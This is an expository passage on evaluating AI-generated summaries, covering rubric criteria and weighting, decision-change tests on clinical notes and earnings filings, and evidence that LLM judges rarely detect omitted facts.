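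Another method derives new criteria for each case from a *gold answer*, an example of a good response. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called DeCE on legal questions. A language model reads the gold answer and lists what any good answer must contain. An LLM judge then scores recall, meaning how fully the output meets those requirements, and precision, meaning how accurate and relevant the output is. Scoring the two separately showed that general-purpose models tended to have better recall, while specialised models had better precision.

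DeCE's scores correlated with those of legal experts at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge giving a single overall score and 0.12 for traditional measures, which mostly compare wording. According to *Thomson* (2026), the later report of a project that uses DeCE, the comparison relied on four experts with at least ten years' experience and on a combined score that gives recall more weight than precision. The experts revised 11.95% of the criteria the language model wrote. That rate is low for an automatic method, but too high for an evaluator to use the criteria without reading them when a single criterion can decide whether an output passes.

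Research on grading computer code also supports tailoring criteria to the case. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which rubrics written for each question far outperformed generic ones.

Experts can also write the criteria themselves and say how much each one matters. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of difficult questions in law and finance, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, excluding zero, with negative weights for things an answer should not contain. The experts first choose one of six levels of importance and then a number within that level's range, which is meant to make the weights more consistent. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the invented discharge summary.

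| Level | Weight | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | States the penicillin allergy |
| Important | 4 to 7 | Explains why she takes a blood thinner |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | Gives the date of the chest X-ray |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Lists her hospital meals |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Gives the wrong date for her next appointment |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | States that she has no known allergies |

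Each PRBench criterion must test only one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information a judge needs. Even with these rules, two experts grading the same answers had an average kappa of 0.589. PRBench's LLM judge, o4-mini, reached 0.603 with the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Both figures are well below the agreement between MedFactEval's jury and its panel. Many PRBench criteria, such as whether an answer explains the concept of a collateral upgrade, require more interpretation than finding a fact in a summary.

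### From a failed criterion to a repair

Developers can use claim-by-claim checking to find wrong statements in an output. With targeted criteria, they can also find what the output should have included but didn't. In MedFactEval, a language model groups the jury's explanations for missing and contradicted facts into a report for the developers.

Grolleau and colleagues used their scores to compare two ways of writing summaries. GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts when it was given all the notes and a single prompt. It included 65% when it drafted a summary from the admission note and the last progress note, went through the remaining notes in order to add what was missing, and then checked for unsupported claims. A score that measured only whether the notes supported the summary's claims might not have shown most of this improvement.

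Gavel's item-by-item results were more specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 models on the overall score, scored 0.97 out of 1 for filing dates but no more than 0.12 on any of the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and the information usually came near the end of long files. This suggested reading each file in sections and updating the checklist after each one. That method captured more of the relevant information than the top five commercial models' summaries, with recall 28.2 percentage points higher on average and 36.6 points higher for settlements. However, it also carried wrong values from one section to the next, which lowered precision.

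DeCE's scores can be sorted by question type in the same way. *Thomson* reports that every model tested had trouble with requests for specific sources and multi-step legal reasoning. Developers could respond by adding training examples of those kinds or sending such questions to a person, but they wouldn't know to do either from a single overall score.

### Scoring the invented summary three ways

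The simplest score is the unweighted share of criteria that the output meets:

unweighted share = criteria met / all criteria

The invented summary includes two of the three key facts, so it scores 67%. This scoring gives the allergy no more weight than the diagnosis, even though the next doctor could probably work out the diagnosis from the rest of the summary.

A weighted share gives more important criteria a larger effect. PRBench uses this formula:

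weighted share = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

The summary scores 2/5, or 40%, under the rubric given earlier, which assigns three of its five points to the allergy. Criteria with negative weights count only in the numerator. If the rubric also subtracted three points for falsely stating that the patient had no known allergies, a summary with that error would score (1 + 1 − 3)/5, or −20%. PRBench averages the scores for all of a model's answers and sets the result to zero only if the average is negative, so good answers elsewhere can offset a harmful one.

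A must-pass criterion prevents this trade within an output. If the allergy is must-pass, the summary fails or its score is capped, however good the rest is. The difference becomes clearer as a rubric grows. Suppose the evaluator adds seven minor criteria worth one point each, such as the date of admission and the name of the ward, and the summary meets them all.

| Scoring rule | Three key facts | Three key facts and seven minor criteria |
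|---|---|---|
| Unweighted share | 67% | 90% |
| Weighted share | 40% | 75% |
| Allergy as must-pass | Fail | Fail |

The summary is no safer than before, but its weighted share has nearly doubled. Raising the allergy's weight to 10 would lower the score to 9/19, or 47%, but adding more minor criteria would raise it again. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue in their review that safety-critical omissions should cap the score. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, the same three researchers have raters score an answer from 1 to 5 in seven domains and separately flag any safety-critical error. They have not yet tested whether raters can use the rubric consistently.

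With must-pass criteria, one mistaken verdict can fail a good output. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly reports a fact as missing 5% of the time. With one must-pass criterion, it will fail 5% of perfect summaries. With ten, if the mistakes are independent, it will fail 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An evaluator can limit this by keeping the must-pass list short and having a person review each failure. It also makes sense to report the share of criteria met, because "fail" alone doesn't distinguish a summary that lacks only the allergy from one that is wrong throughout.

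### Easy criteria met, critical criteria missed

Jiang and colleagues base their case for a cap partly on a finding that language models meet low-stakes criteria while missing those that matter most for safety. The finding comes from *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), which tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult medical scenarios. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and an ideal answer for each, then turned the answers into 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed each rubric.

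| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% to 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| 5 | 108 | 32.4% to 41.7% |

All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one scenario, a woman pregnant with twins had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Labetalol is a standard treatment for the blood pressure, but it can narrow the airways. According to Ismail and colleagues, all three models ruled the drug out when they should have assessed her asthma and weighed the risk against the benefit.

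The striking contrast depends on only ten trivial criteria. Among criteria weighted 3 or higher, the share the models met doesn't fall as importance rises. The trivial criteria may simply have been easier, since the models met nearly all the criteria for style and following instructions but fewer than half of those for reasoning and safety. Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 60%, and the pregnancy scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 criteria that no model met. Without it, the figure is 22 out of 70, or 31%. The tasks also required clinical reasoning, so the results don't show how often a model summarising a record would leave out a critical fact stated in it.

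Weighting had little effect on the scores in Jiang and colleagues' study because the clinicians had given 59% of the criteria the highest weight. Across all 184 criteria, Claude scored 45.1% unweighted and 42.7% weighted, and the difference for the other two models was also about two percentage points. These results give little support to the researchers' inference that an evaluation without weights would hide missed critical criteria. Reporting the critical criteria separately revealed the misses, and an evaluator can do that with or without weights.

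## Whether a faithful output can still change the decision

A decision test compares the decisions readers make from an output with those they make from its source. This directly measures how the output affects decisions, which a claim-by-claim check or a list of key facts does not show. Supporters of this approach consider an output a failure if it leads its reader to a worse decision, even if every sentence in it is correct.

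Goodman, Yi and Morgan (2024) made an early version of this argument in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a Viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*. They point out that the same record allows many accurate summaries, and that differences in length, organisation and tone could all influence a doctor's decision. They also ran demonstrations with ChatGPT-4, which are described in EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*. Identical prompts on identical discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also varied depending on whether the concern was a heart attack or pneumonia.

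In another example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". A claim-by-claim check would count this as one error, but fever completes the usual picture of pneumonia and could settle the diagnosis for a doctor. Goodman and colleagues called for standards that go beyond accuracy, and for clinical testing before such tools become widely available. Their examples show that summaries vary, but not how often the variation changes what doctors do.

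### Better for one decision, worse for another

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another whatever the decision. By an "experiment" he meant anything that gives evidence about an unknown state of the world, so a medical record counts, and so does a summary of it. His definition, which he took from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, is as follows:

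a is more informative than b if, for every set of possible actions A, R(a, A) contains R(b, A)

Here R(a, A) is the set of results a person can achieve by seeing a and then choosing from A. Each result lists the expected loss in every possible state of the world. In other words, a person can achieve by seeing a anything they can achieve by seeing b.

This holds only if someone who has a can produce b from it by discarding information or adding random noise, without learning anything more about the world. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, calls b a *garbling* of a. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a source is always more informative than its garblings, but he could prove the converse only for cases with two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with showing that the two ideas are equivalent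 for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and he removed that restriction.

A summary written only from a record adds no information, so it can never be more useful than the record to an ideal reader, who has unlimited time and draws the right conclusion from everything. An evaluator can call one summary better than another for every decision only if someone could write the worse one from the better one alone. This is usually impossible when each contains something the other lacks.

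Suppose a patient's record shows whether she has a fracture, which would require surgery, and whether she is allergic to penicillin, which would require a different antibiotic. Half of all patients have the fracture, half have the allergy, and neither fact predicts the other. Summary A reports only whether she has the fracture and summary B only whether she has the allergy, so a doctor who reads just one summary has to guess on the other decision.

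| Text | Claims supported | Facts kept | Right about surgery | Right about the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | n/a | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Summary A | 100% | 1 of 2 | 100% | 50% |
| Summary B | 100% | 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% |

The two summaries have identical scores for support and retention, but a reader couldn't work out the allergy from A or the fracture from B. A surgeon deciding whether to operate therefore needs A, while a doctor choosing an antibiotic needs B.

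The harm from wrong decisions matters as well as how often they happen. Suppose instead that 10% of patients are allergic, that giving penicillin to one of them causes 100 units of harm, and that giving the alternative to someone who could have had penicillin causes one. An ideal reader of summary A would notice that it doesn't mention allergies and give everyone the alternative, for an average harm of 0.9 units per patient. A doctor who took the omission to mean "no known allergies" would give everyone penicillin, for an average harm of 10 units. That doctor would still choose correctly for 90% of patients, so a decision test that only counted correct choices would make the summary look fairly safe.

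Real readers also differ from the ideal reader in ways that Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover. Two summaries with the same facts in a different order are equally informative by his definition, since anyone could turn one into the other. Goodman and colleagues worry that doctors might still decide differently. A doctor with ten minutes may also decide better from a good summary than from a record as long as a novel. The theorem explains why a summary can be enough for one decision and not for another, but an evaluator needs an experiment to learn how real readers will respond.

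### Counting changed verdicts on company reports

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, with language models as the readers. They used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results to investors. These sources came from large American companies in the S&P 100 index and covered three quarters of fiscal 2025. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced each source to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.

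Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the source or the summary. Each estimated the probability that the evidence pointed to a loss of more than 5% on the company's shares in the next quarter ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). The researchers averaged three readings of each text and took the most likely label as the verdict. They used two measures:

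flip rate = documents whose verdict changes after summarising / all documents

total variation distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

Suppose a model gives a filing probabilities of 20% bear, 50% neutral and 30% bull, and gives the summary 10%, 40% and 50%. The verdict flips from neutral to bull, and the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20. If the summary had produced 30%, 45% and 25%, the verdict would have stayed neutral, but the distance would still be 0.10. The distance therefore reflects changes in confidence that the flip rate doesn't count.

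Models sometimes give a different answer when they read the same text twice. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues had the models reread each source, without a summary, and counted how often the verdict changed. The table gives averages for the two models.

| Text compared with the source | Filings: flips | Filings: distance | Calls: flips | Calls: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, read again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
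| Summary from a simple prompt | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| Summary from a prompt asking for context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |

Summarising changed the verdict more than four times as often as rereading did. For filings, the verdict flipped 33.0% of the time with Gemini as the reader and 29.9% with Claude, so the result didn't depend on one reader. In a smaller test with one reader, even summaries with 40 bullet points flipped the verdict much more often than rereading did.

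The choice of summarising model also mattered. Lee and colleagues compared four models and found that two summaries of the same document led to the same verdict only about 75% of the time on average. Some models tended to push the verdicts on particular companies towards bear, and others towards bull. An investor who always used the same summarising model might not notice this bias.

### Caveats that disappear

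To investigate why verdicts changed, the study used a language model to split each source into separate facts and sort them into three groups. *Headline* facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. *Context* facts affect how a reader should interpret a headline, for example by giving a comparison, an offsetting loss or a warning that the rise may not last. The remaining facts are boilerplate. In the filings, context facts made up 25% of the source but only 9% of the summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, so more of their context fitted into 20 bullet points.

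On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, for example, managers described Golden Dome, a possible new source of work, as fluid and impossible to quantify yet. They also warned that they couldn't rule out further problems with older programmes. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome the main new upside and left out the warning. Another kept both qualifications. The Gemini reader's verdict was neutral for the source and the second summary, but bull for the first.

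To test whether missing context caused the flips, Lee and colleagues added omitted facts back to summaries that had changed the verdict. For filings, adding context facts restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16% to 19%. Some verdicts were probably close enough to change with any new text, so the difference of 18 to 21 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of context than the 37% alone. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, where context facts restored the verdict in 33% of cases and the other facts restored it in 19% to 27%.

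Most flips therefore remained even after the context was restored. Some may have come from the wording or the order of the bullet points, and some from plain errors. Lee and colleagues describe the summaries as fluent and factually plausible, but they don't report a support score for the ones that changed a verdict. Calling Golden Dome a main upside, for instance, arguably claims more than the managers did, and a strict claim-by-claim check might have flagged it. The study gives good evidence that lost caveats can change a verdict, but it doesn't establish how many of the 31.5% came from summaries with no unsupported claims.

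A different prompt, which asked the summarising model to keep the comparisons and qualifications that give each figure its meaning, reduced flips for the filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. For earnings calls, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The prompt also told the model that a reader would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullet points, so the summaries may have improved partly because the model tailored them to that judgment. That is reasonable if investors will use the summaries that way, but the result provides less assurance to a lender reading the same summary to decide whether the company can repay a loan.

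### The most reliable summaries and the worst predictions

In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) compared a decision test with ordinary quality scores. They produced three summaries of each of 64,734 hospital admission notes. The "one-step" summary came from a single prompt. The "structured" summary had four sentences, on the reason for admission, medical history, examination, and family and social background. A model summarised those sentences again to produce the "distilled" version.

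An LLM judge scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including factual reliability (whether they avoided invented facts) and relevance (whether they kept the important medical details). The researchers then trained three language models to predict from each kind of text whether the patient had heart failure. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column averages the three models.

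| Text | Average words | Factual reliability | Relevance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | n/a | n/a | 0.938 |
| One-step | 262 | 3.75 | 4.19 | 0.927 |
| Structured | 195 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 0.921 |
| Distilled | 87 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 0.900 |

The distilled summaries scored best for factual reliability but produced the worst predictions. A hospital that chose summaries by factual reliability alone would have picked the version that lost the most information about heart failure.

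By these word counts, the distilled summaries are 4.7 times shorter than the notes. The paper's abstract describes them as "about 20 times smaller", which may confuse length with the paper's ratio of 19.8 between the percentage of text removed and the percentage of AUROC lost. The difference matters to anyone using the study to decide how short a summary can safely be, because a summary 20 times shorter than the notes would have only about 21 words.

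The fall in AUROC is modest, and much of it comes from one model. Phi-4 scored 0.873 on the distilled summaries, while the other two models scored 0.917 and 0.911. Without Phi-4, the distilled summaries still come last, but they average 0.914 against 0.919 for the structured ones. The versions also differed in which model wrote them, as well as in length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the distilled summaries, and Phi-4, which was also the judge, wrote the other two versions. Two clinicians who compared summaries of 18 notes showed no statistically significant preference for any version on any criterion.

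Each model was trained on thousands of examples of one kind of text, so it could learn which details in that kind of summary tend to accompany heart failure. It might predict heart failure from swollen legs and breathlessness, even if the summary omitted the patient's history of heart disease. The trained model is therefore something like Blackwell's ideal reader, and its score measures how much information the summary still contains. A doctor reading one such summary for the first time might miss the same clues, or might use medical knowledge to see more in them.

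### When people make the decision

Both studies used models in place of people. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which could make the effect in their results larger or smaller than it would be for people. They told their models to ignore any prior knowledge of the company, while a human analyst who follows Lockheed Martin would probably know about the troubled older programmes and supply the missing caveat. But people may respond to emphasis or tone that doesn't change a model's decision.

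*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second possibility. The researchers took 100 written medical cases and had one AI agent playing a doctor question another playing the patient, which could answer only from the case. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers as a third-person summary, with instructions not to change the content. Medical students (36 across the whole study) read the original cases, the conversations or the summaries, and decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed further resources such as a test or a referral. No student saw two versions of the same case.

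The students recommended more self-management and fewer resources when they read the conversations and summaries than when they read the original cases. They also agreed with one another least on the summaries, with a kappa below 0.21. The four language models that answered the same questions didn't show this shift, so an evaluator who used only models as readers would have missed it. However, the models may have had little room to shift, since they recommended extra resources almost every time in the study's other experiments.

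The students' decisions may have changed because of missing information, not only because of the format. If the AI doctor never asked about a symptom, the patient's answers would not include it, and a faithful summary of the conversation could still leave out part of the original case. The results also don't show whether the students' decisions got worse, since some of the original cases may have prompted unnecessary tests.

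People also often disagree when they read the same text. The students' kappas across the study were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. If half the answers to a question are yes, two students reading the same case would disagree 30% to 40% of the time. A hospital that gave the record to one doctor and the summary to another would therefore see many differences in decisions that the summary didn't cause. The hospital would need several readers for each version, and it would need to measure how often readers of the record disagree with each other, much as Lee and colleagues measured rereading.

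Framing may affect people outside medicine too. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in 21.86% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in 5.94%. According to Lee and colleagues, the same study found that AI-written content could change what people decide to buy.

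Readers may also ignore a summary. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models to Support Chart Review* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues gave physicians AI summaries to help them answer questions about patients' charts. The summaries didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. The physicians' comments suggested that some had stopped using the summaries after noticing what seemed to be minor inaccuracies, although the researchers didn't measure this directly. In a decision test, a doctor who ignores the summary and reads the chart will reach the same decision as a doctor given only the chart, so the summary will appear to have passed. The finding is also a reason to check small facts, because a wrong X-ray date may not affect treatment but could make a doctor distrust a summary that is right about the allergy.

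### When the decision from the source is wrong

Lee and colleagues treat the verdict from the full source as the standard, so a summary that changes the verdict is marked down even if the new verdict is better. They partly tested this assumption in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. They used a more elaborate method there, in which a model compares two summaries, checks their disagreements against the source, and selects the better-supported one. Forecasts from these summaries correlated with actual returns 8.3% more strongly than forecasts from the original documents did. Forecasts from simple summaries did worse than both.

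Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal reader couldn't have gained anything from a summary drawn only from the source. The forecasting system was evidently not an ideal reader, and may have handled a short text better than a long one, so some verdicts that differed from the source-based one were probably improvements. The figures are relative changes over three quarters, without margins of error, so the 8.3% could easily be smaller or larger in another year. The poor forecasts from simple summaries still suggest that many of the flips those summaries caused were harmful.

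A record can also mislead both its own readers and those who read a summary of it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used a language model to insert possible but unsupported diagnoses into hospital records, then had other models summarise each patient's stay. The main summarising model carried over 24.6% of inserted diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main condition, and 16.1% of unrelated ones. It almost always presented them as possibilities, as the altered record did, and standard quality scores didn't detectably change. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the insertions genuinely unsupported. Seven of those reached the summaries, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

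A decision test against the altered record might well pass these summaries, because a doctor reading the record would see the same false lead. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing predictions with each patient's recorded diagnosis, as Oss Boll and colleagues did, or by asking a panel of experts what the right treatment would have been. But outcomes can go against a sound judgment, as when share prices fall after a well-founded "bull" verdict, and experts may disagree. These standards also don't separate the quality of the summary from the quality of the source.

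### One decision at a time

A decision test shows only whether an output supports the decision being tested. In the DistillNote study, the prompt for the medical history instructed the model to mention allergies only if clinically relevant. A summary that left out a penicillin allergy could still have supported a correct prediction of heart failure. The next doctor to treat the invented pneumonia patient has to choose an antibiotic, manage her blood thinner and decide whether she needs another X-ray. A summary that passes a test on one of these decisions may not support the other two.

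Rare but serious failures are also hard to find in a random sample. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin and a model omits the allergy from 5% of their summaries. Among 300 patients, the evaluator should expect 1.5 dangerous summaries. If readers change their minds on 7% of cases when they read the same text twice, about 21 decisions will change by chance, and any changes caused by a missing allergy will be very hard to pick out. An evaluator worried about allergies would do better to test only patients whose allergy rules out the usual antibiotic.

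The evaluator can also use a small decision test to choose criteria for a larger check. Lee and colleagues' method of adding facts back would work on the invented summary. Adding the allergy would change the next doctor's choice of antibiotic, but correcting the X-ray date wouldn't. Once a test on a few dozen patients shows which missing facts change a treatment, the evaluator can check every summary for those facts without asking a doctor to make each decision twice.

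## Whether missing information can be detected

A judge using a broad measure, such as whether a summary is complete, has to notice unaided that something in the source is missing from the output. For the pneumonia patient, that means noticing that the summary leaves out the allergy. If the allergy is on a list of targeted criteria, the judge only has to look for it, but the list doesn't cover omitted facts that nobody put on it.

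Most of the evidence so far suggests that LLM judges can't reliably notice missing facts. If they could, there would be a strong case that a broad check is safer, because it could catch omissions nobody had anticipated.

### How common omissions are

Audits of AI scribes usually find more omissions than any other kind of error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) summarise three audits by other researchers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. They also cite the pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where physicians reviewing 356 AI drafts of their own notes reported accidental omissions in 18%.

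In the team's own audit of three commercial scribes, omissions made up only 23.1% of the confirmed errors. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important, leaving 618 confirmed. Of the possible omissions, 6.1% were confirmed, compared with 32.2% of the possible wrong doses. This method may undercount omissions, because a reviewer can settle a dispute about a dose by quoting the transcript but can often argue that a missing detail wasn't worth recording.

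When the researchers gave one of the models a more lenient instruction and changed nothing else, the share of possible errors it accepted in a sample rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Because the error count depends so heavily on the reviewing standard, it is hard to know what share of scribes' errors are omissions. Counting notes with omissions, instead of individual errors, gives more consistent results. The audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the physicians' 18%.

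### Finding a gap in a text

*Absence Bench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find missing text in a much simpler setting. It gave each model a document and a copy with some parts removed, and asked which parts were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes.

Scores for detecting omissions varied widely with the type of document. In the results that Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0 out of 100 on number sequences but 40.0 on code. Reasoning raised its average score only from 66.9 to 69.6. According to Fox and colleagues, models in the same study found inserted text with F1 scores between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the type of document, and their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find omissions. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may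 do better.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces. An omission leaves no text for the model to attend to. Inserting markers where text had been removed restored much of the lost performance, but an evaluator can't do this without already knowing where the omissions are.

Summaries are harder still to check, because they are supposed to leave most of the source out.

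### Errors in doctors' own notes

To test whether a judge can detect omissions, researchers need notes that they know are missing a fact. The obvious method is to compare the AI's note with a doctor's note and count any fact that appears only in the doctor's as an omission. Several public datasets pair consultations with doctors' notes that can be used this way.

Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare 98 of these notes with transcripts of the consultations. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how someone understands or treats the patient. The 53 British notes averaged 10.7 and the 45 American notes averaged 7.1. One doctor told a patient "I think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded the contusion as a definite diagnosis.

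The 100% figure is partly due to the model's strict standard. The British notes are also brief by design, so their writers may have left out many of the missing facts on purpose. Even if missing facts are not counted, there are still about 4.8 material discrepancies per British note and 3.0 per American note. These are errors, unsupported statements, and possibilities recorded as certainties.

An evaluator who uses a doctor's note as the answer key may penalise an AI for including something the doctor forgot, or overlook a fact that both left out. These notes can still suggest what a doctor considers important, but someone needs to check them against the source first.

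### Building 500 pairs of notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, uses a test that Sebastian Fox and colleagues built from transcripts. Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, and the team discloses that it builds AI evaluation tools commercially. The study had no outside funding, and the team designed the method it recommends. The researchers have released the test notes, the prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can check the results.

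The consultations involved actors, simulated patients or scripts written for the study. The researchers used language models for each step:

1. A model read the transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts a complete note should contain. Other model calls checked the list for unsupported or trivial items.
2. A model corrected an existing note against the transcript and the list, producing a "clean" note.
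3. A model made one change to the clean note. It removed a fact, added an unsupported statement or altered a correct one.
4. Further model checks confirmed that the change had worked, and the researchers discarded pairs that failed.

The researchers tested the first step on consultations for which human authors had already listed the facts. The model found 646 of the 650 listed facts.

Removing a fact completely was often difficult because 32% of the facts examined in the clean notes appeared more than once. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks in the latest round of construction. The researchers therefore also included notes that lacked the main statement of a fact but still contained a fragment or a full restatement of it.

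The finished set has 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with a commission error. The main results use 495 of them (293 omissions and all 202 commission errors) and 112 clean notes.

### What ordinary judges missed

The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model, which answered without reasoning first. Some designs checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether the note left out anything important. The judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers asked it either once or eight times.

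The main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The table shows four of the designs.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
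|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

A hospital wouldn't have a clean version of each note for comparison, so it would need to know how often a judge flags notes with omissions and how often it flags clean ones. The design in the bottom row flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. When that design gave yes-or-no verdicts instead, it flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions, but also 32.1% of clean notes, which doctors would then have to reread.

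A Gemini model showed a similar gap between the two kinds of error, though it did better on single notes. When asked once for a score covering both support and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. The researchers couldn't turn off its reasoning, so they don't know how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

### Remedies that failed

Combining three changes (asking about completeness, using scores and repeating the question) raised the judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.500 to 0.634, but the judge still wasn't useful on single notes.

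The researchers also reworded the prompt of a judge that Composo uses in its own evaluations. Deleting the instruction that omissions are not errors lowered the share of omissions the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. Every version flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

Next, they used a program called GEPA, which rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. The most promising rewrite gained 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on 47 consultations that GEPA had not used.

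Giving the judge time to reason helped more, raising one design's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on those 47 consultations. Its results on added and altered content also improved, so omissions remained much harder to find than additions or alterations.

### Listing the facts first

The most effective change was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. For the pneumonia patient, the judge would list her penicillin allergy while reading the record, then check whether the summary mentioned it. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this procedure.

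In the pipeline, one model lists facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts, which leaves about 38 per note, and grades the rest by importance. A judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if it lacks any fact graded critical. MedFactEval checks key facts in much the same way, but uses lists of three facts that physicians chose.

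The *single call* uses one prompt for the whole procedure, in which the judge lists the transcript's facts, checks the note for each, and gives a score. GEPA generated this prompt in an earlier search. Without reasoning, the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of clean ones. It did much better when the researchers let it reason, ran it three times, and flagged notes that scored below 10 out of 10 in at least two runs.

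| Notes flagged | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| All notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Notes that restated the removed fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Clean notes (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |

The single call found more omissions and cost less per note, but a doctor can't tell from its low score which fact is missing, as they can from the pipeline's output. The false-alarm rates are imprecise because they come from false alarms on only three and seven of the 112 clean notes.

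Most of the pipeline's advantage came from judging each fact separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list, it reached 0.786.

Averaging those verdicts would have lost much of the benefit. Notes with an omission contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for clean notes, because one missing fact barely changes an average over 38. On the 47 consultations, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. A must-pass criterion has the same advantage over an average.

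### Most omissions still escape

The pipeline missed about 75% of notes with an omission, and the single call missed about 63%. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, 150 of which lack an important fact. At the study's rates, the pipeline would correctly flag 37 of those 150 and wrongly flag 23 of the other 850. The single call would correctly flag 55, miss 95, and wrongly flag 53.

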